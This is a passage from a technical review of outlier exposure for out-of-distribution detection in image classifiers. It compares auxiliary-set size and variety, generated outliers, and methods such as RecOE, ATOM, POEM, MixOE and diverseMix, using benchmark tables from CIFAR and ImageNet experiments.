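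Detection of other near outliers also improved, but proportionally less than detection of far ones. The CIFAR-10 classifier's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 images fell from 43.5% to 28.0%, which was still the worst result among its eight test sets. The Places365 classifier's FPR95 fell from 86.3% to 65.3% on ImageNet photographs and from 19.9% to zero on SVHN.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain the two failures, but the formula for the optimal prediction suggests one reason for the failure on Places69. Confidence falls where images are common in the auxiliary set relative to the labelled data. A photograph of an unfamiliar kind of scene probably looks much more like the labelled scenes than like a typical ImageNet picture, so training would do little to lower the network's confidence on it.

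This explanation fits the CIFAR-100 case less well. Hendrycks and colleagues removed only the CIFAR images themselves from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the rest very likely still included plenty of cars, ships and horses. A more plausible cause is that some CIFAR-10 outliers closely resemble the known classes. A network that must be confident about CIFAR-100's pickup trucks will have trouble giving low confidence to CIFAR-10's trucks. CIFAR-100 is also harder to classify. In recent tests by Wan and colleagues, a ResNet-18 correctly classified 77% of CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 95% for CIFAR-10. A classifier that is often unsure about its own classes gives many in-distribution images low confidence, so a confidence threshold flags them along with the outliers.

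### Emojis and letters

The SVHN classifier's results are the best evidence that the auxiliary set does not need to resemble the test outliers. Two of its test sets look like neither house numbers nor the web photographs in its auxiliary set. Icons-50 contains icons and emojis, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out its number icons. Chars74K contains photographed characters, and they left out the digits and the letters that look like digits, such as "O" and "l". Outlier exposure cut FPR95 from 11.4% to 0.3% on Icons-50 and from 6.4% to 0.1% on Chars74K.

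The letters are the more interesting case because they look more like house numbers than a typical web photograph does, so the classifier could not have rejected them just by learning what web photographs look like. It seems to have learned a narrower sense of what house numbers look like, one that excluded letters too.

This is limited evidence, partly because the ordinary SVHN network was already good at the task. Its AUROC was 96.4% on the icons and 97.9% on the characters, which left little room for improvement. House numbers also look much alike, so a network can satisfy both parts of the loss by being confident about them and unconfident about everything else. This is much harder for a classifier whose known classes range from animals to vehicles. Some of the web images may also have contained lettering.

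Dhamija and colleagues, by contrast, had found that training on CIFAR images did not help their handwritten-digit network reject letters. Hendrycks and colleagues used a much larger and more varied auxiliary set, one of several differences between the experiments that could explain the conflicting results. In preliminary experiments, they also used 80 Million Tiny Images with a classifier for MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, and its AUPR rose from 94.2% to 97.0%.

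Outlier exposure cut the CIFAR-10 classifier's FPR95 on Rademacher noise from 47.6% to 0.5%, even though the classifier never trained on noise. But the Tiny ImageNet classifier barely improved on the same kind of noise.

### Plain outlier exposure in recent comparisons

Newer papers usually include plain outlier exposure as a baseline, which shows how the method performs with current training schedules. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used Wide ResNet 40-2 with 300,000 random images from 80 Million Tiny Images. They started from a half-trained network and trained it for 50 more epochs with the auxiliary images, because they found that the 2018 settings performed much worse. These are their FPR95 figures, with in-distribution images as the positive class (iSUN is another collection of scene photographs):

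| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 44.2% | 1.4% | 74.8% | 38.7% |
| LSUN | 27.6% | 0.9% | 54.7% | 18.3% |
| iSUN | 69.6% | 2.2% | 93.9% | 36.4% |
| Textures | 60.0% | 2.8% | 88.8% | 43.1% |
| Places365 | 65.7% | 9.6% | 83.2% | 52.5% |
| Average | 53.4% | 3.4% | 79.1% | 37.8% |

The detector has little room to improve on these test sets with CIFAR-10, but with CIFAR-100 it still misses more than a third of the outliers. None of the five sets contains near outliers.

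The ordinary network with maximum softmax probability is a weak baseline, so part of this gain is possible without auxiliary images. The energy score on the same kind of network averaged 35.7% on CIFAR-10 and 62.8% on CIFAR-100. The best method in the table that trains without outliers is KNN+, which trains the network to cluster images of the same class and then scores a new image by its distance to the training images. It reached 13.0% and 45.2%, although Wu and colleagues copied these figures from an earlier paper. Outlier exposure's advantage over KNN+ is only about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100.

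Wan and colleagues followed the OpenOOD protocol, which includes near outliers. The test sets are the near and far ones listed earlier, with MNIST added to the far group, and the ResNet-18 networks and auxiliary images are those of the AOE comparison. The last column is T2FNorm, which changes how the network trains on its labelled images and uses no outliers:

| Known classes | Test outliers | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, outlier exposure | FPR95, T2FNorm |
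|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 48.2% | 19.8% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 31.7% | 13.1% | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.8% | 30.7% | 58.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 58.7% | 54.8% | 51.3% |

Here detection improved more on near outliers than on far ones, the reverse of the 2018 pattern. T2FNorm, which uses no auxiliary images, did at least as well as outlier exposure on far outliers. The CIFAR-100 classifier gained only 3.9 points on far outliers, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points across runs.

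The near-outlier result for CIFAR-10 is less impressive than it looks, because it averages an FPR95 of 36.7% on CIFAR-100 images with 3.0% on Tiny ImageNet. The auxiliary images came from other classes of the same Tiny ImageNet family, so the network had seen very similar images. CIFAR-100 images, which had no such close matches in the auxiliary set, remained difficult to detect.

Detection also depends heavily on the choice of network. In tests by Wan and colleagues with CIFAR-100, plain outlier exposure did much better on far outliers with a Wide ResNet than with ResNet-18. A DenseNet, with an FPR95 of 52.3%, was nearly as weak as ResNet-18. On near outliers, FPR95 hardly varied between networks, staying between 30.3% and 32.0%. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, also with CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 was 37.8% with Wide ResNet 40-2, 46.4% with a Wide ResNet half as wide, 57.0% with ResNet-18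 and 62.1% with DenseNet-121. These comparisons cover only networks trained with auxiliary images, so they do not show whether the Wide ResNet gains more from the method or is already better at detecting outliers without it.

### Separating the features

Several recent methods act on a network's features, the numbers that the last layer turns into logits, rather than on its output, as uniform targets do. Wide ResNet 40-2 has 128 features per image. Wu and colleagues start from neural collapse, the observed tendency of well-trained classifiers to align the features of all images in a class with that class's weights in the last layer. With ten classes, the in-distribution features then occupy about ten of the 128 dimensions.

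Wu and colleagues found that outlier exposure moves unfamiliar images away from the known classes but mostly leaves them in the same few dimensions. They keep the uniform penalty and add a loss equal to the average absolute cosine between an auxiliary image's features and each class's weights. The loss is zero when the features are at right angles to every class's weights. All the logits are then zero, apart from the constant the last layer adds to each, and the prediction is uniform. The new loss is stricter than the old penalty, which only requires the logits to be equal.

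This loss alone lowered the average FPR95 from 3.4% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.8% to 33.3% on CIFAR-100. A second loss, which pulls in-distribution features toward their class's weights, made results slightly worse on its own, but using both losses lowered the average to 2.5% on CIFAR-10 and 29.5% on CIFAR-100.

### RecOE

Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their method, RecOE, learns two subspaces of the feature space, one for the labelled images and one for the auxiliary images. A subspace is a set of directions, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. On CIFAR-10 each subspace has 64 directions, so together they could fill the 128-dimensional feature space without overlapping.

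The method first scales each image's features to length 1 and subtracts the mean for the subspace in question, giving a vector $\hat z$. It then projects this vector onto the subspace and measures what is left over, the reconstruction error:

$$E_j(x) = \lVert \hat z_j - U_j U_j^\top \hat z_j \rVert^2$$

where $U_j$ contains the directions of subspace j, which is either "in" or "aux". The detection score is $E_{aux}(x) - E_{in}(x)$, and a low score marks an outlier. Take a feature space with two dimensions, ignore the means, and let the in-distribution subspace be the horizontal axis and the auxiliary subspace the vertical one. An image at (0.8, 0.6) leaves an error of 0.36 on the horizontal axis and 0.64 on the vertical one. Its score is 0.28, so it looks more like the labelled images.

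Training adjusts the network and both subspaces together, using the ordinary cross-entropy on labelled images plus three more terms:

- A fitting term makes each subspace reconstruct its own images well.
- A separation term penalises an image whose error in the opposite subspace is below a margin.
- A small orthogonality term discourages the two subspaces from sharing directions.

RecOE uses the auxiliary set but does not train the network to make unconfident, uniform predictions on it, so it is related to outlier exposure but not strictly a version of it.

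Shen and colleagues tested RecOE on CIFAR-10 with Wide ResNet 40-2, Tiny ImageNet as the auxiliary set and ten epochs of fine-tuning. They chose its settings on validation outliers taken from the 2018 work. FPR95 again treats in-distribution images as positive:

| Test outliers | Ordinary | Outlier exposure | Feature separation | RecOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.3% | 21.8% | 14.9% | 11.3% |
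| Places365 | 60.8% | 44.9% | 21.2% | 8.3% |
| iSUN | 56.8% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 53.6% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.6% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The published averages are 13.8% for outlier exposure, 9.0% for the feature separation method of Wu and colleagues, and 4.4% for RecOE. About four fifths of RecOE's gain over outlier exposure comes from Places365 and nearly all the rest from Textures, as outlier exposure had already solved the other three sets. RecOE's average AUROC was 98.7%, compared with 97.5% for outlier exposure, and its fine-tuning took 18% longer per epoch.

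The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Plain outlier exposure averaged 3.4% in experiments by Wu and colleagues, who used the same network and known classes but a different auxiliary set, a longer training schedule and some different test sets. The two tables don't show which difference matters most, or whether RecOE would still help with the stronger setup. Shen and colleagues also did not test near outliers for CIFAR-10 or use CIFAR-100 as the known classes.

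Both main terms of the loss are needed on CIFAR-10. Removing the fitting term raised FPR95 to 14.9%, and removing the separation term raised it to 29.2%, both worse than plain outlier exposure. Removing the orthogonality term raised FPR95 only to 4.8%, which is within the variation between runs.

RecOE's second subspace adds little on ImageNet with 1,000 classes. FPR95 was 61.9% for plain outlier exposure, 36.3% for RecOE, and 38.2% for a variant with only the in-distribution subspace. The 1.9-point gap between the last two is slightly smaller than RecOE's standard deviation between runs. Shen and colleagues also set the separation margin on ImageNet to 5, which the reconstruction error can never reach. The error is the squared distance between a vector of length 1 and a mean of such vectors, so it is at most 4. The penalty therefore never switches off, although they describe it as stopping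 once an image clears the margin.

RecOE gave mixed results when the known classes and the auxiliary images came from the same source. With 100 ImageNet classes as the known classes and 800 others as the auxiliary set, it lowered FPR95 from 69.2% to 63.6%, but AUROC also fell, from 85.8% to 80.8%. RecOE therefore did better at the single threshold that FPR95 measures, but was worse overall at ranking outliers below in-distribution images.

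## How large and how varied must the auxiliary set be?

The auxiliary sets used for these results range from 597 classes of Tiny ImageNet to 80 million web images. Experiments that change only the auxiliary set suggest that the variety of the images matters more than their number, and that photographs work much better than noise.

### The number of images

Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, or 0.06% of the collection, worked almost as well as all of it. Each CIFAR training set is the same size. Their ten epochs of fine-tuning use about a million auxiliary images, so each image in the smaller set appears about 20 times, shifted or mirrored at random. They give no figures for this comparison and do not name the known classes.

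A random sample of 50,000 images keeps most of the variety of the full collection, so this result does not show that 50,000 images of a few kinds would work as well.

### Variety

To test variety, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as its auxiliary set. These are average AUPR figures, for which chance is about 17%. The first and last rows come from their main experiments:

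| Auxiliary set | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5% |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5% |

Going beyond 50 classes barely helped. The first ten classes gave about three fifths of the improvement that the full collection gave.

CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so adding classes probably also added images, and the table alone cannot separate the two effects. In the size experiment, 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images apparently score close to 90%, while all 100 CIFAR-100 classes, also 50,000 images, should score a little over 85%. The gap must come from what the images show, and variety is the most obvious difference.

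Using CIFAR-10 as the auxiliary set for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved on ordinary training, even though CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 images. An auxiliary set with ten classes had helped the CIFAR-10 classifier a lot, so the variety needed probably grows with the variety of the known classes. Another possible cause is that some CIFAR-10 images, such as trucks, resemble CIFAR-100's own classes.

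Images too unlike the known classes also make a poor auxiliary set. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) compared three auxiliary sets, with Tiny ImageNet as the test outliers. Generated images that closely resemble the known classes worked best, followed by CIFAR-100 and then SVHN, though even SVHN was better than using no outliers.

*RODEO* (2025) reports a similar result for two detectors, ALOE and ATD, which train on outliers and on adversarial images, whose pixels have been changed slightly to fool the network. The researchers replaced the usual Tiny ImageNet pool with SVHN (house numbers), MNIST (handwritten digits) or Gaussian noise. The detectors became notably worse at telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, especially under attack. The researchers attribute this to the new pools being further from CIFAR-10. But the new pools are also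 much less varied than Tiny ImageNet, so the experiment cannot show which difference was responsible.

### Noise and generated images

In the 2018 experiments, the network just memorised noise when it was used as the auxiliary set, although noise is the most convenient choice because anyone can generate as much as they like. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a related problem with text, where detection improved significantly when they preprocessed the auxiliary text to look more like the labelled text. They suggest that without this step, a network can meet the training objective by learning a superficial cue that separates the two sources.

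Images from a GAN look more like photographs than noise does, but they helped little. These are FPR95 figures from the comparison with Lee and colleagues' method, with outliers as the positive class:

| Known classes | Ordinary | GAN images | GAN images, then real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |

With GAN images alone, FPR95 got worse on CIFAR-10 and barely changed on CIFAR-100, although AUROC rose slightly on both. The last column shows what photographs add to a network already trained with a GAN, so it doesn't isolate the effect of photographs alone. Hendrycks and colleagues left Tiny ImageNet and Places365 out of the comparison because GANs of that type could not reliably generate such images.

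Generators have improved since. In *On Outlier Exposure with Generative Models*, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2022) sample outliers from the low-density regions of a generative model, which produce unusual images. The method needs no real outliers and works with existing pretrained generators. In the notes to their code, they report that the generated images tend to give better detection than uniform noise, which is a weak baseline.

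Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned Wide ResNets on about 10,000 images generated by BigGAN, a larger and later GAN trained only on the known classes. Their method alters the images during training to make them harder to reject, and it beat plain outlier exposure. Both methods used generated images, so the result does not show how either compares with using photographs.

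Diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step, are the strongest challenge to real images. *Dream the Impossible* introduces Dream-OOD, which uses a diffusion model to make photo-realistic outliers from only the labelled images and their class names. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, its FPR95, which is measured at a single threshold, was 40.3%, much better than the 54.3% for outlier exposure with 300,000 real images. Its AUROC, which measures ranking overall, was slightly worse, at 90.2% compared with 91.3%.

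The baseline may be weak. Wu and colleagues got an FPR95 of 37.8% on CIFAR-100 from plain outlier exposure, also with 300,000 real images, but they used a different network and training schedule, which could easily account for the gap. Real images clearly work better than those from the 2018 GAN, but neither real nor diffusion-generated images are clearly better than the other. Text-to-image diffusion models also learn from enormous collections of real pictures, so a pool generated by one still depends on real images indirectly.

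### One normal class and a handful of photographs

Some anomaly detection experiments seem to contradict this, because a few dozen auxiliary photographs were enough. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2021) and *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022), which come from largely overlapping groups, study a task with only one known class. They treat one class of a dataset, such as CIFAR-10's airplanes, as normal and train on its images together with an auxiliary set. At test time, the other nine classes are the outliers. Both papers repeat this with each class as the normal one and average the AUROC.

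Uniform targets cannot work here. With only one class, K is 1, and softmax always gives that class a probability of 1. The simplest alternative is a binary classifier that learns to tell normal images from auxiliary ones. Ruff and colleagues compare this with a hypersphere classifier, which turns an image into a feature vector z and takes the probability that the image is normal to be

$$e^{-\lVert z \rVert^2}$$

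Training draws normal images toward the point z = 0 and pushes auxiliary images away from it. A binary classifier instead splits the feature space with a flat boundary and accepts as normal everything on one side, however far it is from the normal images. Such a classifier is usually expected to fail on unfamiliar outliers unless the auxiliary set covers nearly everything that is not normal.

Liznerski and colleagues found that it did very well. Their auxiliary sets were 80 Million Tiny Images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-22K for a set of 30 ImageNet classes, in both cases without the images of the dataset under test:

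| Method | Auxiliary images | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, 30 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | None | 64.8% | 61.1% |
| CSI | None | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| Hypersphere classifier | Full set | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Binary classifier | Full set | 96.1% | 97.7% |

Deep SVDD is what the hypersphere classifier becomes without any outliers, and CSI was the best earlier method that trains from scratch without them.

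The binary classifier also needed very few outliers. Ruff and colleagues report that 64 random photographs were enough to beat earlier methods on the ImageNet classes, and that 128 made it competitive with methods that use no outliers on CIFAR-10. Liznerski and colleagues report that beating earlier methods on ImageNet took about 256, probably because the result to beat had risen from 85.7% to 91.6%. The hypersphere classifier was better with the fewest outliers, but the binary classifier overtook it at eight images on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on ImageNet.

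Liznerski and colleagues then tried a single auxiliary image. For each normal class, they searched for the most useful image with an evolutionary algorithm, training a new network for each candidate. The search started from 64 random images and, over 50 rounds, kept the better ones and replaced some with similar images. The best images gave the hypersphere classifier an average AUROC of 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes, about as good as 32 random images. However, the search chose each image by its AUROC on the test images, so these figures show the best case rather than typical performance. The worst images lowered the hypersphere classifier to 43.3% on CIFAR-10 and the binary classifier to 26.3% on ImageNet, both below chance. Many of the worst images had colours similar to the normal class, which suggests that near outliers are a poor choice when the auxiliary set is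 very small.

Variety matters less in this task too. When Liznerski and colleagues used CIFAR-100 classes as the auxiliary set, a single random class was enough for good detection, though more classes helped. A network trained only to tell automobiles from beavers was competitive at detecting images that weren't of automobiles, even though the test contained no beavers.

Ruff and colleagues suggest that one photograph is so useful for training because it contains information at many scales, from fine texture to overall layout. To test this, they blurred the 64 auxiliary images for the ImageNet classes, and even a slight blur sharply reduced the AUROC. But they left the normal images sharp, so the network could have just learned to treat blurry images as outliers, which would fail on the sharp outliers in the test.

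Later results also cast doubt on the explanation. Liznerski and colleagues filtered all the images in the same way, including the test images, and repeated the search for the best single image. With nearly all the fine detail removed, the hypersphere classifier's best AUROC fell only from 77.7% to 77.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.3% to 77.2% on ImageNet. These results are for one carefully chosen image rather than 64 random ones, but fine detail does not seem to be essential.

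### Why many known classes need more

Learning what sets one class apart is much easier than learning what sets a hundred apart. Ships share a few features that random photographs mostly lack, so a small sample of photographs can be enough to identify those features. The images of a hundred known classes have far less in common, and a random photograph is likely to resemble at least one of them. A classifier must also separate the known classes from one another, whereas these anomaly detectors have no labels to learn.

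Liznerski and colleagues reversed the task, treating all but one of the classes as normal and the remaining class as outliers. Both classifiers needed more auxiliary images to do well than in the original task, and their results were slightly worse even with the full set. The reversed task is closer to detection with many known classes, although the networks still trained without class labels.

A larger auxiliary set does not make up for irrelevant images. MVTec-AD is a dataset of manufactured items, such as screws and bottles, where the outliers are defective items. With all of ImageNet-22K as the auxiliary set, the hypersphere classifier reached an AUROC of about 70% and the binary classifier 66%, while the best specialised methods reach about 99%. Changing the number of auxiliary images made almost no difference.

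Pretraining can provide much of the benefit of an auxiliary set. Liznerski and colleagues also used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, without any further training. They scored each image by whether it matched a caption naming the normal class better than the caption "a photo of something". This gave an AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on the ImageNet classes, better than every network in the table above. Fine-tuning with auxiliary images added only 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, but it raised the AUROC on handwritten digits from 59.0% to 96.0%. Liznerski and colleagues note that CLIP's pretraining data may have included pictures of the test classes, but they cite evidence that removing such overlap makes little difference to CLIP's performance on average.

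### Pools that favour some classes

A large and varied auxiliary set can still contain many more images that resemble some known classes than others, which in theory lowers the network's confidence unevenly across classes. Suppose the pool for a ten-class network contains many cat-like animals and few vehicles. With λ = 0.5, the formula for the optimal prediction gives a confidence of 0.70 to a cat image that is as common in the pool as in the labelled data, and 0.96 to a truck image that is ten times as common in the labelled data as in the pool. A detector with one threshold for all classes would then wrongly flag more cats than trucks.

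Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, measure the imbalance with an ordinary trained classifier. They run it on the auxiliary set and count the images $N_j$ that it assigns to each known class j. They then give every auxiliary image x a number that is high if the classifier assigns it to a class that attracts many of the others:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} f_j(x)\,\frac{N_j}{N_1 + \dots + N_K}$$

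Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and horses assigns 70% of the pool to dogs, 20% to horses and 10% to cats. A wolf image with probabilities of 0.8 for dog and 0.1 for each of the others has a Z of 0.59. A lynx image with 0.8 for cat and 0.1 for each of the others has a Z of 0.17.

Choi and colleagues build this into the energy margin, which penalises auxiliary images whose energy is below a level $m_{out}$. They raise the level by αZ, where α is a constant, and multiply the penalty by Z, so the network must give the wolf a higher energy than the lynx and is penalised more if it doesn't. The published formula has a sign reversed, so as printed it would penalise auxiliary images for having too much energy, contradicting the text.

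Pushing harder on images like the wolf makes sense if the network also tends to classify the test outliers as dogs. It may also raise the energy of real dogs, which is the unevenness described above. Choi and colleagues report better detection than the plain energy margin in ordinary image classification, in classification where some known classes have far fewer images than others, and in pixel-by-pixel labelling of street scenes. For the street scenes, they made outliers by pasting in objects cut from other photographs.

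Their settings suggest that balance matters much less for ordinary classification than for street scenes. They raise each class's share of the pool to a power γ and rescale the shares to sum to 1 before computing Z. A power of 0 makes all shares equal, which switches the balancing off. They used 3 for street scenes, 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and 0.025 for CIFAR-100. At 0.025, a class that has 100 times as many auxiliary images as another gets only 12% more weight.

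On CIFAR-100, Z is close to 1/100 for every image. With the paper's α of 100, the method raises the energy level for all auxiliary images by about 1 and cuts the weight of their penalty to about a hundredth. Any gain there probably comes more from those two changes than from balancing the classes.

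## Can training pick or alter the auxiliary images to get more from them?

The uniform penalty barely changes the network once its prediction for an auxiliary image is close to uniform. Most images in a large and varied pool probably reach that point early, so much of the computation on a random batch has little effect. Some researchers therefore select the auxiliary images that are still difficult for the network, and others alter the images to make them more difficult. All FPR95 figures below treat in-distribution images as the positive class.

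### Picking hard images

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues tried online hard example mining, which gives difficult outliers more weight in the loss. It improved detection of the hardest test outliers but slightly worsened detection of noise and other images without plausible local detail. They give no figures, but conclude that training on outliers close to the known classes is not necessarily enough for a network to detect other kinds.

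Hard images are also more likely to be mistakes. If the network is confident about an auxiliary image, the image may be a difficult outlier, or it may actually show a known class. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, therefore let training skip the most difficult images. Their network has a reject class, and they choose new auxiliary images for each epoch:

1. They draw 400,000 images at random from the pool.
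2. They run the current network on these images and sort them by reject-class probability, lowest first, so the hardest outliers come first.
3. They skip a fraction q of the list and train on the next 100,000 images.

With q = 0.125, for example, training skips the 50,000 hardest images and uses the next 100,000. Chen and colleagues call this method NTOM. ATOM adds adversarial training, which changes the pixels of half the outliers in each batch slightly to fool the detector. These are ATOM's FPR95 figures for unaltered test outliers, with 80 Million Tiny Images as the pool:

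| q | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hardest images) | 0.1% | 2.2% | 44.4% |
| 0.125 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 26.9% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 32.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.9% | 5.4% | 38.6% |

The hardest images work best for SVHN, whose house numbers have little in common with the pool. Chen and colleagues attribute the different pattern on CIFAR to images in the pool that nearly duplicate images of the known classes. They chose q using separate validation outliers, which gave 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 value was not the best one for the test outliers, so their reported 32.3% was not tuned on the test.

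Selecting the outliers helped in this setup. ATOM had an FPR95 of 1.7% on CIFAR-10 and 32.3% on CIFAR-100, while the same adversarial training with randomly chosen outliers gave 2.7% and 51.5%. NTOM, without adversarial training, reached 1.9% and 36.9%.

Changing the auxiliary pool improved ATOM about as much as ATOM had improved on plain outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, with Tiny Images as the pool, FPR95 was 49.2% for plain outlier exposure and 32.3% for ATOM. When Chen and colleagues replaced Tiny Images with ImageNet-RC, a downscaled version of ImageNet, ATOM's FPR95 fell to 15.5%. With the new pool, q = 0 was best for all three classifiers, because far fewer of its images were near-duplicates of images from the known classes.

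Chen and colleagues also prove a result for a toy case where the in-distribution data form a single round cloud (a Gaussian) in d dimensions. In one example, learning a robust detector takes on the order of d^(3/4) in-distribution points without outliers and √d with well-chosen ones. For d = 10,000, that is 1,000 points versus 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof assumes the pool contains some outliers all around the edge of the cloud, which no one can check for real images.

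### Sampling a boundary

NTOM ranks images with the network's current boundary between known and unknown, which may be wrong, particularly early in training. *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) instead considers many plausible boundaries and draws one at random for each epoch. This is Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance using what a system has learned against exploring what it hasn't.

They add a second branch to the classifier, which computes $w^\top \phi(x)$ from the features $\phi(x)$ of an image. The result should be positive for outliers and negative for in-distribution images, so the boundary is where it equals zero. To find plausible values of w, Ming and colleagues fit a linear regression to recent images, with a target of 3 for auxiliary images and −3 for in-distribution ones. These correspond to outlier probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The regression is Bayesian, which means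 that it gives a probability distribution over w:

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\sigma^{-2}A^{-1}\Phi y,\; A^{-1}\big), \qquad A = \sigma^{-2}\Phi\Phi^\top + \Sigma^{-1}$$

Here Φ holds the features of the recent images, y their targets, σ² the assumed noise in the targets and Σ the prior covariance of w. The matrix A is large in feature directions that the recent images cover well, so samples of w vary little in those directions. They vary more in poorly covered directions, so the boundary moves most there.

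At the start of each epoch, Ming and colleagues draw one w and compute $w^\top \phi(x)$ for 400,000 images from the pool. They keep the 50,000 images with values closest to zero and train the network on them for one epoch with the energy margin. They then update the distribution of w using features from the last four epochs.

They compared POEM with other methods on a DenseNet, using ImageNet-RC as the pool for all of them:

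| Training | Choice of auxiliary images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform targets | Random | 9.7% | 19.5% | not given |
| Energy margin | Random | 4.6% | 19.3% | 5.0 hours |
| NTOM | By current network's score | 4.4% | 20.0% | 7.4 hours |
| POEM | Near a sampled boundary | 2.5% | 15.1% | 10.3 hours |

POEM's gain of about four points on CIFAR-100 is well above its standard deviation of 1.2 points over five runs, but POEM takes twice as long to train as the energy margin. NTOM did no better on CIFAR-100 than the energy margin with random images, despite its large gain on Tiny Images. POEM's advantage doesn't come from training on more of the pool, since FPR95 fell only from 19.25% to 19.19% when Ming and colleagues tripled the number of random images in energy-margin training, while training time rose to 8.9 hours.

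Ming and colleagues also prove that choosing outliers near the boundary improves a bound on the detector's error. They assume that the test outliers come from the same distribution as the auxiliary images, so the proof does not cover unfamiliar outliers.

### Mixing images

Picking images helps only if the pool contains useful ones. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) show a case where the pool apparently did not. They trained classifiers on aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds, with between 90 and 200 known classes. Classes held out from the same dataset served as near outliers, and images from the other three datasets as far outliers. At a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, most existing detectors caught more than about 80% of the far outliers, but on three of the four datasets none caught even 30% of the near ones.

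Plain outlier exposure, a version with hard example mining, and the energy margin all helped with the far outliers, but none reliably beat an ordinary network on the near ones. In plots of the images' features, the auxiliary images surrounded the far outliers but missed much of the area where the near ones lay.

Their method, MixOE, fills this gap by blending a labelled image with an auxiliary one. If a is the labelled image's share of the blend and U is the uniform distribution, then

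$$\tilde{x} = a\,x_{in} + (1-a)\,x_{aux}, \qquad \tilde{y} = a\,y + (1-a)\,U$$

The target confidence for the blend is $a + (1-a)/K$, where $a$ is the known image's share and $K$ is the number of classes, so it falls steadily as the auxiliary image's share grows. With 150 classes, an equal blend has a target of 0.503. Another version pastes a patch of one image into the other. On all four datasets, MixOE detected both kinds of outliers better than existing methods or about as well. A sparrow blended with a teapot does not look like an unfamiliar species of bird, so the method relies on the network becoming less confident whenever the evidence for a known class weakens.

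Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, blend auxiliary images with each other instead. On average, their method, diverseMix, gives more weight to the image that the network currently scores as more like the known classes. It converts the two images' scores into shares $s_i$ and $s_j$ that add up to 1, then draws the first image's weight from a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha s_i$ and $\alpha s_j$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. The first image's average weight is therefore $s_i$.

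These are their FPR95 figures for a DenseNet, with ImageNet-RC as the pool:

| Auxiliary images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmixed | 5.4% | 16.3% |
| Blended with random weights | 4.0% | 12.6% |
| Patches pasted between images | 5.8% | 16.0% |
| diverseMix | 1.9% | 8.5% |

On CIFAR-100, simple blending and the adaptive weights each account for about half of the gain. Adding noise, cutting out patches or changing the colours of the auxiliary images did worse than simple blending, and on CIFAR-100 worse than leaving the images unmixed.

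Yao and colleagues also test the variety of a pool separately from its size, which the 2018 experiments with CIFAR-100 classes could not do. Shrinking the pool while keeping 1,000 categories hardly changed detection on CIFAR-100. When they fixed the number of images at 10% of the pool and reduced the number of categories, every method they tested did significantly worse. DiverseMix remained the best throughout.

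On ImageNet-200, the gain was only on far outliers, where FPR95 fell from 55.0% with plain outlier exposure to 48.6%. On near outliers it rose slightly, from 59.1% to 59.8%. MixOE also beat plain outlier exposure on far outliers, at 50.5%, but did much worse on near ones, at 68.4%. That is a poor result for a method designed for near outliers, though ImageNet-200's classes are much less alike than the species in a bird dataset.

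### Moving images toward the worst case

 

Several methods change an auxiliary image in whichever direction makes the network more likely to accept it. Botschen and colleagues, who trained on generated images, take a single step in pixel space. They move each auxiliary image x against the gradient of its energy E:

$$\hat{x} = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x E(x)\big)$$

This lowers the image's energy, which makes it look more like the known classes to the network, and training then pushes the network's prediction for it back toward uniform. Detection improved as the step size ε grew, then levelled off and declined slightly. Random noise helped less, especially on CIFAR-100. Also altering the labelled images, in the opposite direction, made results significantly worse, so the researchers dropped it.

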